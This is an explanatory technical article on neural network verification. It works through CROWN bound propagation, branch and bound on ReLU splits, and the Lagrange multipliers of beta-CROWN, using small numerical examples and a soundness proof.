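# Lagrange multipliers for ReLU splits and cutting planes in neural network verification

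## The verification problem, linear bounds and branch and bound

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. The usual example is robustness, which requires that if an image classifier labels a picture correctly, no small change to the pixels, up to a stated size, alters the label. Testing can find a failure in the region around a picture but cannot rule one out, because the region contains infinitely many other pictures.

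Most work in the field concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best current verifiers combine two techniques and run them on graphics processors (GPUs). Branch and bound splits the problem into subproblems by fixing whether particular ReLUs are on or off. Linear bound propagation then computes a lower bound on the network's output for each subproblem. For some time the two worked poorly together, because the fast bounding step ignored the constraints that branching had just created. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by attaching a Lagrange multiplier to each of those constraints. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022)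 extended the approach to arbitrary extra linear constraints, in a method called GCP-CROWN.

### Verification as minimization

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce every property to one canonical form. Suppose the requirement is that some weighted sum of the network's outputs exceeds a number b. Adding a last layer with those weights and a bias of −b produces a network with a single output f, and the requirement becomes f(x) > 0 for every input x in the region C. For robustness, f is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and C is a box around the picture. The verifier therefore wants to know the sign of

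f* = min f(x) over all x in C.

A single input x in C with f(x) < 0 refutes the property, and gradient descent can often find one. If the search fails, the property may still be false, because f is not convex and gradient descent may have stopped in a local minimum. Proving the property requires a lower bound on f(x) that holds for every x in C. The property holds if this bound is positive, but if it is negative, the property may be false or the bound may be loose.

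A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. Finding f* exactly would make a verifier both sound and complete, but this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the rest concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden neurons. Write z for a neuron's value before the ReLU (its pre-activation) and ẑ = max(0, z) for its value afterwards (its post-activation). Then

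z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

z₃ = x₂ + 1

f = 2.9 − ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ − ẑ₃

The property to prove is f > 0. The true minimum is easy to find in this example because f is concave, since each ẑ is a convex function of the inputs and f subtracts all three. A concave function on a box takes its lowest value at a corner. The output is 0.4 at (1, 1), 0.9 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 2.9 at (−1, −1), so f* = 0.4 and the property is true. This method doesn't work for real networks, whose weights mix signs from layer to layer, so f is neither concave nor convex. Even if f were concave, a box around a 28-by-28-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check.

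### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

All the difficulty comes from some of the ReLUs. The verifier first computes intermediate bounds, which are proven limits l ≤ z ≤ u on each pre-activation over the whole region. In the first layer, each input lies between −1 and 1, so z differs from its constant term by at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For z₁, the constant term is −1.5 and that sum is 2, so −3.5 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.5.

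| Neuron | l | u | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | unstable |
| z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −2 | 2 | unstable |
| z₃ = x₂ + 1 | 0 | 2 | always active |

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged and ẑ = z. If u ≤ 0, it always returns zero and ẑ = 0. Both cases are linear. A neuron is unstable when l < 0 < u, meaning its input can take either sign. The graph of ẑ against z then has a kink at zero, so no single linear equation can describe it.

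Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the kinked graph with three linear inequalities:

ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, and ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. With every unstable neuron relaxed this way, minimizing f becomes a linear program (LP), which has a linear objective and linear constraints. Good LP solvers have existed for decades. The relaxed problem includes every feasible point of the original problem and some others, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on f*.

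The looseness of the bound depends partly on the area of each neuron's triangle, |l|·u/2, which is 0.875 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2. Tighter intermediate bounds shrink the triangles, but they don't remove a second source of looseness. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the triangle is not the tightest convex relaxation once a layer has several neurons, because relaxing them one at a time discards the dependencies between them.

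### The CROWN backward pass

An LP solver is a heavy tool for this job. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a much lighter one, CROWN, which gets a lower bound by substitution alone. It keeps two lines for each unstable neuron. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is ẑ ≥ αz, where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1. (For positive z, αz is at most z; for negative z, it is at most zero. So the line never rises above the ReLU.)

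The pass starts at the output, where f is already a linear function of the last layer's post-activations, and works back towards the input. Suppose ẑ appears in the current expression with coefficient a. CROWN replaces it with

- z, if the neuron is always active;
- 0, if it is always inactive;
- the lower line αz, if it is unstable and a ≥ 0;
- the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l), if it is unstable and a < 0.

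The last two cases ensure that the expression never exceeds f. A positive coefficient calls for the lower line, because decreasing ẑ decreases the expression, while a negative coefficient calls for the upper line. After the replacement, the expression is in terms of pre-activations, which are linear in the previous layer's post-activations. Substituting those in moves the expression back one layer, and the step repeats until only the inputs remain.

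In the example both unstable neurons have coefficient −1, so both take the upper line. For neuron 1 this is 0.5(z₁ + 3.5)/4 = 0.125z₁ + 0.4375. For neuron 2 it is 0.5z₂ + 1. Neuron 3 passes through unchanged, and so

f ≥ 2.9 − (0.125z₁ + 0.4375) − (0.5z₂ + 1) − z₃.

Writing each z in terms of the inputs and collecting terms gives

f ≥ 0.65 − 0.625x₁ − 0.625x₂.

A linear function can be minimized over a box without a solver by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller. Here both inputs range from −1 to 1, so the minimum is the constant minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, 0.65 − 1.25 = −0.6.

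The unsplit bound is −0.6 and the true minimum is 0.4, so the bound does not prove the property, even though the property is true. Both minima occur at the corner (1, 1), and the gap of 1.0 between them comes from the second ReLU. At that corner z₁ = 0.5, the right-hand end of its range, where the upper line touches the ReLU. But z₂ = 0, where the upper line allows ẑ₂ to be 1 and the real value is 0. An LP solver using the same triangles would do no better, because only their upper edges matter for this f and CROWN already uses them.

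Deeper networks also require bounds on their hidden neurons. CROWN computes these layer by layer from the input, treating each hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network and running a backward pass for it. With m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. This is still fast by the standards of the field. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They contrast this with Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, which could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons.

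The slope α played no part above because no unstable neuron had a positive coefficient. To see it matter, keep the same z₂ and take a different output, g = ẑ₂ − 0.5x₁. Now ẑ₂ has coefficient +1, the lower line applies, and

g ≥ (α − 0.5)x₁ − αx₂,

whose minimum over the box is −|α − 0.5| − α. Zhang and colleagues choose α by a simple rule: 1 if u ≥ |l|, and 0 otherwise. The rule minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Here u = |l| = 2, so the rule sets α = 1 and the bound is −1.5. Any slope between 0 and 0.5 would have given −0.5, which is the true minimum of g. The line that fits one neuron best is not always the line that bounds the output best, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) gives the same warning about relaxations that are only locally optimal.

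Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the slopes can be tuned. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tunes them with gradient steps, using the automatic differentiation software that trains networks. With the best slopes and fixed intermediate bounds, the backward pass reaches the same value as the LP, so without branching a verifier can in principle drop the LP solver and still get an equally tight bound.

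### Branch and bound on ReLU signs

If the bound is negative and the verifier has found no counterexample, it splits the problem on an unstable neuron, creating one subproblem with the added constraint z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0. The ReLU is the identity in the first and zero in the second, so neither subproblem needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. Every input in C belongs to at least one of the two, so if f is positive throughout both, it is positive throughout C.

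The verifier bounds each subproblem and discards any whose lower bound is positive. It splits the others again on further neurons, building a search tree. The lowest bound among the remaining leaves is a lower bound for the original problem, and it tends to rise as the tree grows. The search ends when no leaf remains or when some concrete input gives a negative output. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of signs, four in the example. A real network has too many combinations to check, so the verifier has to discard subproblems early.

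Alternatively, the input box can be split, which works very well when there are few inputs. On a set of 188 properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, Bunel and colleagues settled 98.4% within an hour by splitting the box, while Reluplex had reached 79.3% after two hours. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and halving one pixel's range achieves very little, so for image networks Bunel and colleagues split ReLUs instead. Their method, BaBSR, scores every unstable neuron by a rough estimate of how much splitting it would raise the bound. A single backward pass computes all the scores.

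*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several complete verifiers designed on different principles were all forms of branch and bound. They also relied on linear programming (LP). In Ehlers's tool, Planet, a Boolean satisfiability solver proposed the on/off states, and before each branching step an LP solver checked whether the relaxed network could still satisfy all the constraints. Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm, the classical method for solving LPs. BaBSR called a commercial LP solver for every subproblem.

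Xu and colleagues give two good reasons for using LP solvers to compute bounds in branch and bound. First, LP bounds were much tighter than those from bound propagation with heuristic slopes, though tuning the slopes α can close this gap. The second reason was harder to address, because an LP solver can add a split as another linear constraint, while the backward pass of bound propagation has no way to include it.

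In the example, the split z₁ ≥ 0 means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, which confines the inputs to a triangle in one corner that covers 1/32 of the box. An LP solver would minimize only over this triangle. Bound propagation can use part of the information. It raises l to zero, treats neuron 1 as active and drops its relaxation. But its final step still minimizes over the entire box, including inputs that violate the split.

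Worse, two splits can contradict each other, so that no input satisfies both. The verifier should then discard the subproblem. An LP solver detects that the constraints have no solution, but plain bound propagation still returns a number, possibly a negative one, and may do so even after every neuron has been split. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound using only such bounds is incomplete.

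The LP solver was slow. Bunel and colleagues report more than two seconds per LP on a digit-recognition network with 4,804 ReLUs. At that rate, their one-hour limit allows fewer than 1,800 subproblems, which makes for a tiny search tree. Even on a reduced network with 1,226 ReLUs, each LP took 0.17 seconds. LP solvers also run poorly on GPUs, whereas a backward pass consists of the matrix operations that GPUs were built for and can process hundreds of subproblems in one batch.

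As a compromise, Xu and colleagues ran bound propagation with tuned slopes on a GPU and called the LP solver only when the search seemed stuck, which in their experiments meant that 12,000 subproblems were unresolved. On the deepest of their three test networks, the average time fell from 2,855 seconds with BaBSR to 82. But the bounds computed between LP calls still ignored the split constraints, so the search was presumably visiting many subproblems that a better bound would have closed.

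### Lagrange multipliers and weak duality

Lagrange multipliers are a standard way to account for a constraint without enforcing it. For example, the minimum of x over the interval from −1 to 1, subject to x ≥ 0, is 0. Dropping the constraint gives −1, which is a valid but loose lower bound.

We can write the constraint as −x ≤ 0, multiply its left side by a number μ ≥ 0, and add the result to the objective. The new objective is x − μx = (1 − μ)x, and the only remaining restriction is the interval. Its minimum is −|1 − μ|. Setting μ = 0 ignores the constraint and gives −1, μ = 0.5 gives −0.5, and μ = 1 gives the exact answer, 0. Setting μ = 3 gives −2, which is looser than the bound from ignoring the constraint but still a valid lower bound. The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty per unit of constraint violation.

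That none of these values exceeds the true answer is no accident. Consider any problem of minimizing f(x) over a set C subject to g(x) ≤ 0, and pick any μ ≥ 0. At every point that satisfies the constraint, μg(x) is zero or negative, so f(x) + μg(x) ≤ f(x). Extending the minimization to the rest of C can only lower the result further. Hence

min over C of [f(x) + μg(x)] ≤ min over C of f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

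This is weak duality, which holds for f and g of any shape. Maximizing the left side over μ gives the best bound of this kind, but a verifier that stops early or picks μ badly still has a valid bound.

Whether the best μ closes the gap completely depends on the shape of the problem. For example, the minimum of −x² over the interval from −1 to 2, subject to x ≤ 0, is −1, at x = −1. With a multiplier the objective becomes −x² + μx, which is lowest at one end of the interval or the other. The best bound comes from μ = 1, where both ends give −2. For a linear program that has a solution, by contrast, the best multipliers always recover the minimum exactly. Once triangles have replaced the unstable ReLUs, every subproblem in the search tree is a linear program, including its split constraints. Replacing those constraints with multipliers therefore does not loosen the bound in principle, and it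 leaves a minimization over a plain box, which the backward pass can already do.

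## How a ReLU split enters the backward pass as a multiplier

The fast verifier of Xu and colleagues handles a split by setting one of the neuron's bounds to zero: the lower bound l for z ≥ 0, or the upper bound u for z ≤ 0. This makes the neuron linear, but the final minimization still runs over the whole box.

### What the backward pass loses

Ordinary intermediate bounds don't need separate enforcement. If z lies between −2 and 2 for every input in the box, adding −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 as a constraint excludes no input. The split z ≥ 0 does exclude inputs, because z is negative on part of the box. So, as Xu and colleagues point out, the backward pass no longer matches the LP after a split, even with the best slopes and the same intermediate bounds.

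The bound can even get worse after a split. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two neurons that compute the sum and the difference of two inputs. Take such a network, with both inputs between −1 and 1 and a constant k:

h = k + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2. The sum neuron has coefficient +1, so it takes the lower line α(x₁ + x₂). The difference neuron has coefficient −1 and takes the upper line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Before any split, therefore,

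h ≥ k − 1 + (α − 0.5)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂.

Any slope α from 0 to 0.5 gives a minimum of k − 2. This is also the true minimum of h, which occurs at (1, −1).

Now split on the sum neuron and take the branch x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The ReLU becomes the identity, which has the same effect on the formula as forcing α = 1:

h ≥ k − 1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂.

The minimum over the box is k − 3, which is 1 lower than the parent's bound even though the branch contains only half of the inputs. The minimum is this low because of the corner (−1, −1), where x₁ + x₂ = −2 and the identity line lies 2 below the ReLU. The branch excludes this corner, but the final minimization still includes it. Before the split, a small α kept the line close to the ReLU on the negative side. The split fixes the slope at 1 and adds nothing to the bound to compensate.

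A verifier can always keep the parent's bound, since a bound that holds on a region holds on any part of it. This stops the bound from falling, but the split then hasn't improved it in this branch.

Xu and colleagues prove that the search can also fail to finish, using a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0, and the property to prove is that it is at least 0. Splitting both neurons creates four branches. If both neurons are active or both are inactive, the bound is 0. If the first is inactive and the second is active, the backward pass gives −x, whose minimum over the interval is −1. The opposite case gives x, whose minimum is also −1. No input makes one copy of x negative and the other positive, but there are no neurons left to split, so the search cannot improve the two bounds of −1. Xu and colleagues make the search complete by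 checking fully split branches with an LP solver.

### Restoring the constraint for one neuron

In the branch x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 of the network h, the constraint is −(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0. Multiplying the left side by β ≥ 0 and adding it to the linear expression gives

k − 1 + (0.5 − β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂.

Its minimum over the box is k − 3 at β = 0, as before, and k − 2 at β = 1, which recovers everything the branch had lost. Any β from 0.5 to 1.5 also gives k − 2.

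The same method works on the two impossible branches in Xu and colleagues' example. When the first neuron is inactive, the constraint is x ≤ 0 and the expression becomes −x + βx, which is zero for every x when β = 1. When the first neuron is active, the constraint is x ≥ 0 and the expression becomes x − βx, which is also zero when β = 1. Both bounds are now 0, which proves the property without an LP.

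One way to picture β is as a change of slope. In the branch z ≥ 0, a neuron with coefficient +1 contributes z − βz = (1 − β)z, which is a line through the origin with slope 1 − β. Before the split, a lower line of this kind had to stay below the ReLU on both sides of zero, so its slope had to be between 0 and 1. After the split it only has to do so for z ≥ 0, where any slope up to 1 will do, including a negative one. Working through the other cases gives the slopes available once the verifier has multipliers:

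| State of the neuron | Slope of the lower line | Slope of the upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, not split | 0 to 1 | u/(u − l), with an intercept |
| Split, z ≥ 0 | 1 or less | 1 or more |
| Split, z ≤ 0 | 0 or more | 0 or less |

For a lower line, the parent's slope is always still available in the child. So β = 1 could reverse the loosening of the bound described earlier by giving slope 0, which was one of the parent's best choices. For an upper line there was no loosening to reverse, because the exact piece of the ReLU lies on or below the triangle's top edge between l and u, but a multiplier may still improve the bound.

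The multiplier can't be interpreted as a change in slope if the neuron's coefficient is zero, since changing the slope then has no effect. The multiplier still has an effect because β multiplies z directly, not through the neuron's coefficient. Splitting a neuron that has no influence on the output can still exclude the inputs responsible for a bad bound.

### The derivation, layer by layer

For a deep network, β-CROWN inserts these terms as the backward pass reaches each layer. Number the linear layers from 1 to L, and write a layer number as a superscript in parentheses. Layer i computes

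z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is its weight matrix, b⁽ⁱ⁾ its bias, and ẑ⁽⁰⁾ the input x. The output f is z⁽ᴸ⁾.

Wang and colleagues record the splits in layer i in a diagonal matrix S⁽ⁱ⁾. A neuron's entry is −1 if the split is z ≥ 0, +1 if it is z ≤ 0, and 0 if the verifier has not split that neuron. The layer's split constraints can then be written together as S⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ 0. A vector β⁽ⁱ⁾ holds their nonnegative multipliers. Only the entries for split neurons matter, so a subproblem ten splits deep has ten multipliers.

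Suppose the pass has already reached the post-activations of layer i, so that

f ≥ A⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ + c⁽ⁱ⁾.

Here A⁽ⁱ⁾ is a row of coefficients, one for each neuron, and c⁽ⁱ⁾ is a number. The pass starts with A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾ and c⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = b⁽ᴸ⁾. CROWN's next step is to replace each ReLU with a line. Put the slopes of these lines on the diagonal of a matrix D⁽ⁱ⁾ and their intercepts in a vector d⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

f ≥ A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾d⁽ⁱ⁾ + c⁽ⁱ⁾.

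A neuron split to z ≥ 0 has slope 1 in D⁽ⁱ⁾, one split to z ≤ 0 has slope 0, and both have intercept 0. The other neurons follow the rules from the previous section, where the sign of each coefficient in A⁽ⁱ⁾ determines whether the upper or lower line applies.

At this point the expression is linear in z⁽ⁱ⁾, and so are the split constraints. That makes it the natural place to combine them. Consider the term β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾, which multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds up the results. If an input satisfies all the splits in the layer, no part of this sum is positive, and its maximum over β⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0 is 0. If an input violates a split, the sum can grow without limit as that split's multiplier grows. So minimizing over the inputs that satisfy the splits is the same as minimizing over all inputs in C the quantity

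max over β⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0 of [A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾d⁽ⁱ⁾ + c⁽ⁱ⁾].

In this form the multipliers may differ for every input, so a method that propagates one linear expression for the whole region cannot use them. Wang and colleagues therefore exchange the minimum and the maximum, choosing the multipliers first and then minimizing over the inputs. The same β⁽ⁱ⁾ then applies to every input. The exchange can lower the result but not raise it, so it is still a lower bound.

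With β⁽ⁱ⁾ fixed, the coefficients of z⁽ⁱ⁾ are A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾. Substituting W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for z⁽ⁱ⁾ moves the expression down one layer, with new coefficients

A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)W⁽ⁱ⁾

and a new constant

c⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = c⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾d⁽ⁱ⁾ + (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)b⁽ⁱ⁾.

The expression has the same form as at the start of the step, so the backward pass repeats the step at each earlier layer, including that layer's splits, until it reaches the input.

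### The closed form

At the input the expression is A⁽⁰⁾x + c⁽⁰⁾. Collecting the multipliers from all layers into one vector β separates the parts that contain multipliers from the parts that don't. The main theorem of Wang and colleagues states that the minimum of f over the subproblem is at least

max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [(a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c].

The vector a and the number c describe the linear function that the pass would produce from the output alone. Written as a row, a is the product W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾, and c collects the biases and intercepts in the pass. The matrix P has one column for each split. Multiplying the split neuron's pre-activation by its sign in S and carrying the result back through the lower layers gives a linear function of the input. The coefficients of this function form the column of P, and its constant is the matching entry of q.

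In the example network from the previous section, the branch z₁ ≤ 0 has one split, with sign +1. Neuron 1 is in the first layer, so its pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is already a function of the inputs. The column of P is (1, 1) and the entry of q is −1.5. For the rest, ẑ₁ is now 0, neuron 2 keeps its upper line 0.5z₂ + 1, and neuron 3 passes through unchanged:

f ≥ 2.9 − (0.5z₂ + 1) − z₃ = 0.9 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

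So a = (−0.5, −0.5) and c = 0.9. With the multiplier, the expression to minimize is

0.9 − 1.5β + (β − 0.5)x₁ + (β − 0.5)x₂,

and its minimum over the box is 0.9 − 1.5β − 2|β − 0.5|. At β = 0 this is −0.1, which leaves the branch unresolved. At β = 0.5 it is 0.15, which proves the property on the branch. Any β between 0.2 and about 0.54 also gives a positive bound, so the verifier doesn't have to find the best value exactly.

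The minimum over x has a formula whenever C is a norm ball, meaning the set of points within distance ε of a center x₀. In robustness problems x₀ is the original picture and ε the size of the allowed change. The lower bound is then

max over β ≥ 0 of [−ε‖a + Pβ‖* + (Pᵀx₀ + q)ᵀβ + aᵀx₀ + c],

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. If ε limits the change to each pixel separately, the ball is a box and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values. If ε limits the ordinary Euclidean distance, the dual norm is Euclidean length.

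The term with ε in the formula penalizes the total size of the input coefficients, since a steep function can fall a long way within the ball. A multiplier can raise the bound by cancelling some of this steepness. It also shifts the bound up or down by an amount that depends on Pᵀx₀ + q, the values of the signed split expressions at the center. In the example, x₀ is the origin, where z₁ = −1.5, so this shift lowers the bound by 1.5 per unit of β. But as β rises from 0 to 0.5, both input coefficients shrink, which raises the bound by 2 per unit, for a net gain of 0.5 per unit. Beyond 0.5, the coefficients grow again and the bound falls.

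For a network with one hidden layer, a, P, q and c do not depend on β. In deeper networks they can, because the multipliers in one layer change the coefficients in the layers below, and the sign of a coefficient determines whether the backward pass uses the upper or lower line for an unstable neuron. The closed form holds for whichever lines the pass uses. When a coefficient changes sign, the formula changes, but the bound remains continuous because a neuron with coefficient zero contributes zero with either line.

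### A split in a deeper layer

A small network with two hidden layers shows how a multiplier depends on the layers beneath it. It has one input x between −1 and 1. To keep its neurons apart from those of the main example, number them from 4:

z₄ = x and z₅ = x + 1 in the first hidden layer,

z₆ = ẑ₄ − 0.5 and z₇ = ẑ₅ in the second,

y = 1.8 + ẑ₆ − ẑ₇ at the output.

Neurons 5 and 7 are always active, while neurons 4 and 6 are unstable. The branch z₆ ≤ 0 excludes every x above 0.5. Without a multiplier, the backward pass sets ẑ₆ = 0 and derives the bound y ≥ 0.8 − x. The minimum of this bound is −0.2, at x = 1, which the branch excludes. The true minimum of y on the branch is 0.3, at x = 0.5.

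Adding βz₆ gives

y ≥ 1.8 − 0.5β + βẑ₄ − ẑ₅.

The multiplier has brought neuron 4 into the expression, where it was absent before. Its coefficient β is positive, so it takes the lower line αx, and the bound becomes

0.8 − 0.5β − |1 − αβ|.

With α = 1 and β = 1, this is 0.3. With α = 0, it is −0.2 − 0.5β, so the verifier's best choice is β = 0. The multiplier is useless here for every slope α up to 0.5. The lower line has to depend strongly enough on x for the split to exclude anything, so a verifier has good reason to tune α and β together. In the notation of the closed form, the single entry of P is α.

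### How little the code changes

The theorem refers to P, but an implementation never needs to build it. Doing so would mean carrying each split back to the input separately, while the recursion computes the sum a + Pβ in one pass. The complete procedure is short:

```
A = W[L];  c = b[L]
for i = L−1, ..., 1:
    choose D and d from the signs of A, the limits l and u,
        the slopes α and the splits
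    c = c + A·d
    A = A·D + βᵀS          # CROWN has A = A·D here
    c = c + A·b[i]
    A = A·W[i]
return A·x0 + c − ε‖A‖*
```

Only one line differs from CROWN, and Wang and colleagues stress how small this change is. It also adds little computation, because S is diagonal and mostly zeros, so the new term only adds or subtracts one number for each split neuron. Multiplying by the weight matrices still takes the most computation, and that step is the same as in CROWN.

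The new coefficients multiply the layer's bias as well as its weights, which produces the −1.5β term in the example. One formula in the paper's appendix omits this bias term as printed, so an implementer needs the fuller expressions for q and c.

Setting every β to zero turns the new line back into CROWN's. The bound is then the one Xu and colleagues would compute, provided the split neurons keep their exact lines and all the other lines and limits are the same. A verifier that starts from β = 0 and keeps the best bound it finds therefore can't end up with a worse bound by trying multipliers.

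The change is so contained that it fits easily into general software. auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for PyTorch networks, lists split constraints as one mode of its backward pass, alongside plain CROWN and CROWN with optimized slopes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues direct users of their *β-CROWN* code repository to α,β-CROWN, a larger verifier that now contains their implementation.

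### The example network as a search tree

Before any split, the bound for the example network was −0.6. If the verifier splits on neuron 1 first and keeps the other neurons' intermediate bounds unchanged, the branch z₁ ≤ 0 closes at β = 0.5, as shown above.

In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, the ReLU is the identity and the multiplier adds −βz₁. The expression becomes

2.4 + 1.5β − (1.5 + β)x₁ − (1.5 + β)x₂,

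with minimum −0.6 − 0.5β. The best multiplier is 0, and the bound is no better than it was before the split. This is because the lowest point of the expression is the corner (1, 1), which satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Enforcing a constraint cannot help when the minimizing point already obeys it.

The verifier has to split this branch again, on neuron 2. The network is linear in each new branch, with f = 3.4 − 2x₁ − x₂ when z₂ ≥ 0 and f = 3.4 − x₁ − 2x₂ when z₂ ≤ 0. Both expressions have a minimum of 0.4 over the box, so the verifier can close both branches without multipliers.

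| Subproblem | Bound with β = 0 | Best bound with multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The finished tree has three leaves. Without multipliers, the bound for the branch z₁ ≤ 0 stays at −0.1, so that branch also needs a split on neuron 2. Both of its children then get a bound of 0.9, and the tree has four leaves. The multipliers avoid only one leaf here, but in a large network, closing a branch early can avoid a very large number of descendants.

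The simpler approach of using the split to narrow each input's range does nothing in the branch z₁ ≤ 0. The constraint there is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, and since x₂ may be as low as −1, it only implies x₁ ≤ 2.5, and likewise for x₂. The constraint cuts a small triangle off one corner of the box, but each input can still take every value in its original range. The ranges of z₂ and z₃ don't shrink either, so recomputing their limits would leave the bound at −0.1. The constraint can help when applied through the multiplier, because this keeps both inputs together in one inequality.

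In the branch z₁ ≥ 0 the situation is reversed. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 forces both inputs to be at least 0.5, so z₂ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Multipliers can find this range too, if the verifier uses them when it bounds the hidden neuron. On this branch z₁ ≥ 0, so adding z₁ to z₂ can only increase it, and

z₂ ≤ z₂ + z₁ = 2x₁ − 1.5 ≤ 0.5.

Swapping the inputs gives the lower limit of −0.5. With the new limits, the upper line for neuron 2 drops from 0.5z₂ + 1 to 0.5z₂ + 0.25. That raises the branch's bound by 0.75, from −0.6 to 0.15, so the second split is unnecessary and the tree has two leaves. An LP solver that kept the old intermediate bounds would still get a bound of −0.6 on this branch. Wang and colleagues report the same advantage over typical LP verifiers when β-CROWN optimizes the intermediate bounds jointly with the output bound.

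The choice of neuron also matters. If the verifier had split on neuron 2 first, both children would have reached 0.4 immediately, without multipliers or new intermediate bounds, because that neuron's relaxation caused the whole gap. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, the verifier can only estimate which split will help most, and multipliers make a poor choice less harmful.

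## Why every nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound

A verifier optimizes the multipliers by gradient ascent and usually stops before they converge. Stopping early may give a looser bound, but the bound is still valid because, by weak duality, any nonnegative β gives a lower bound on the subproblem's minimum.

### The soundness proof

Take any input x in C that satisfies all the splits of the subproblem. At each layer, the backward pass does three things to its linear expression. It replaces every ReLU with a line, which cannot raise the expression's value at x, because the intermediate bounds hold at x and the line for a split neuron is exact there. It adds the term βᵀSz. At x every entry of Sz is zero or negative, and no multiplier is negative, so this term cannot raise the value either. Finally it substitutes the previous layer's outputs for z, which leaves the value unchanged. The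 expression started out equal to f(x), so when the pass reaches the input,

A⁽⁰⁾x + c⁽⁰⁾ ≤ f(x).

The verifier reports the minimum of the left side over C. That minimum is at most the left side's value at x, and therefore at most f(x). Since x was an arbitrary input in the subproblem, the reported minimum is a lower bound on f over the whole subproblem.

The proof uses only the sign of β. In the branch z₁ ≤ 0 of the example network, the bound is 0.9 − 1.5β − 2|β − 0.5|, and the true minimum of f on the branch is 0.9:

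| β | Lower bound on the branch | Proves f > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.54 | 0.01 | yes |
| 1 | −1.6 | no |

At β = 1 the bound is −1.6, which is true but useless. No choice of β ≥ 0 gives a number above 0.9.

The linear function is a lower bound on f only within the branch. With β = 2, it equals 0.9 at the corner (1, 1), where f is 0.4. This does not invalidate the branch's bound, because (1, 1) violates z₁ ≤ 0 and belongs to the other branch, which has its own bound.

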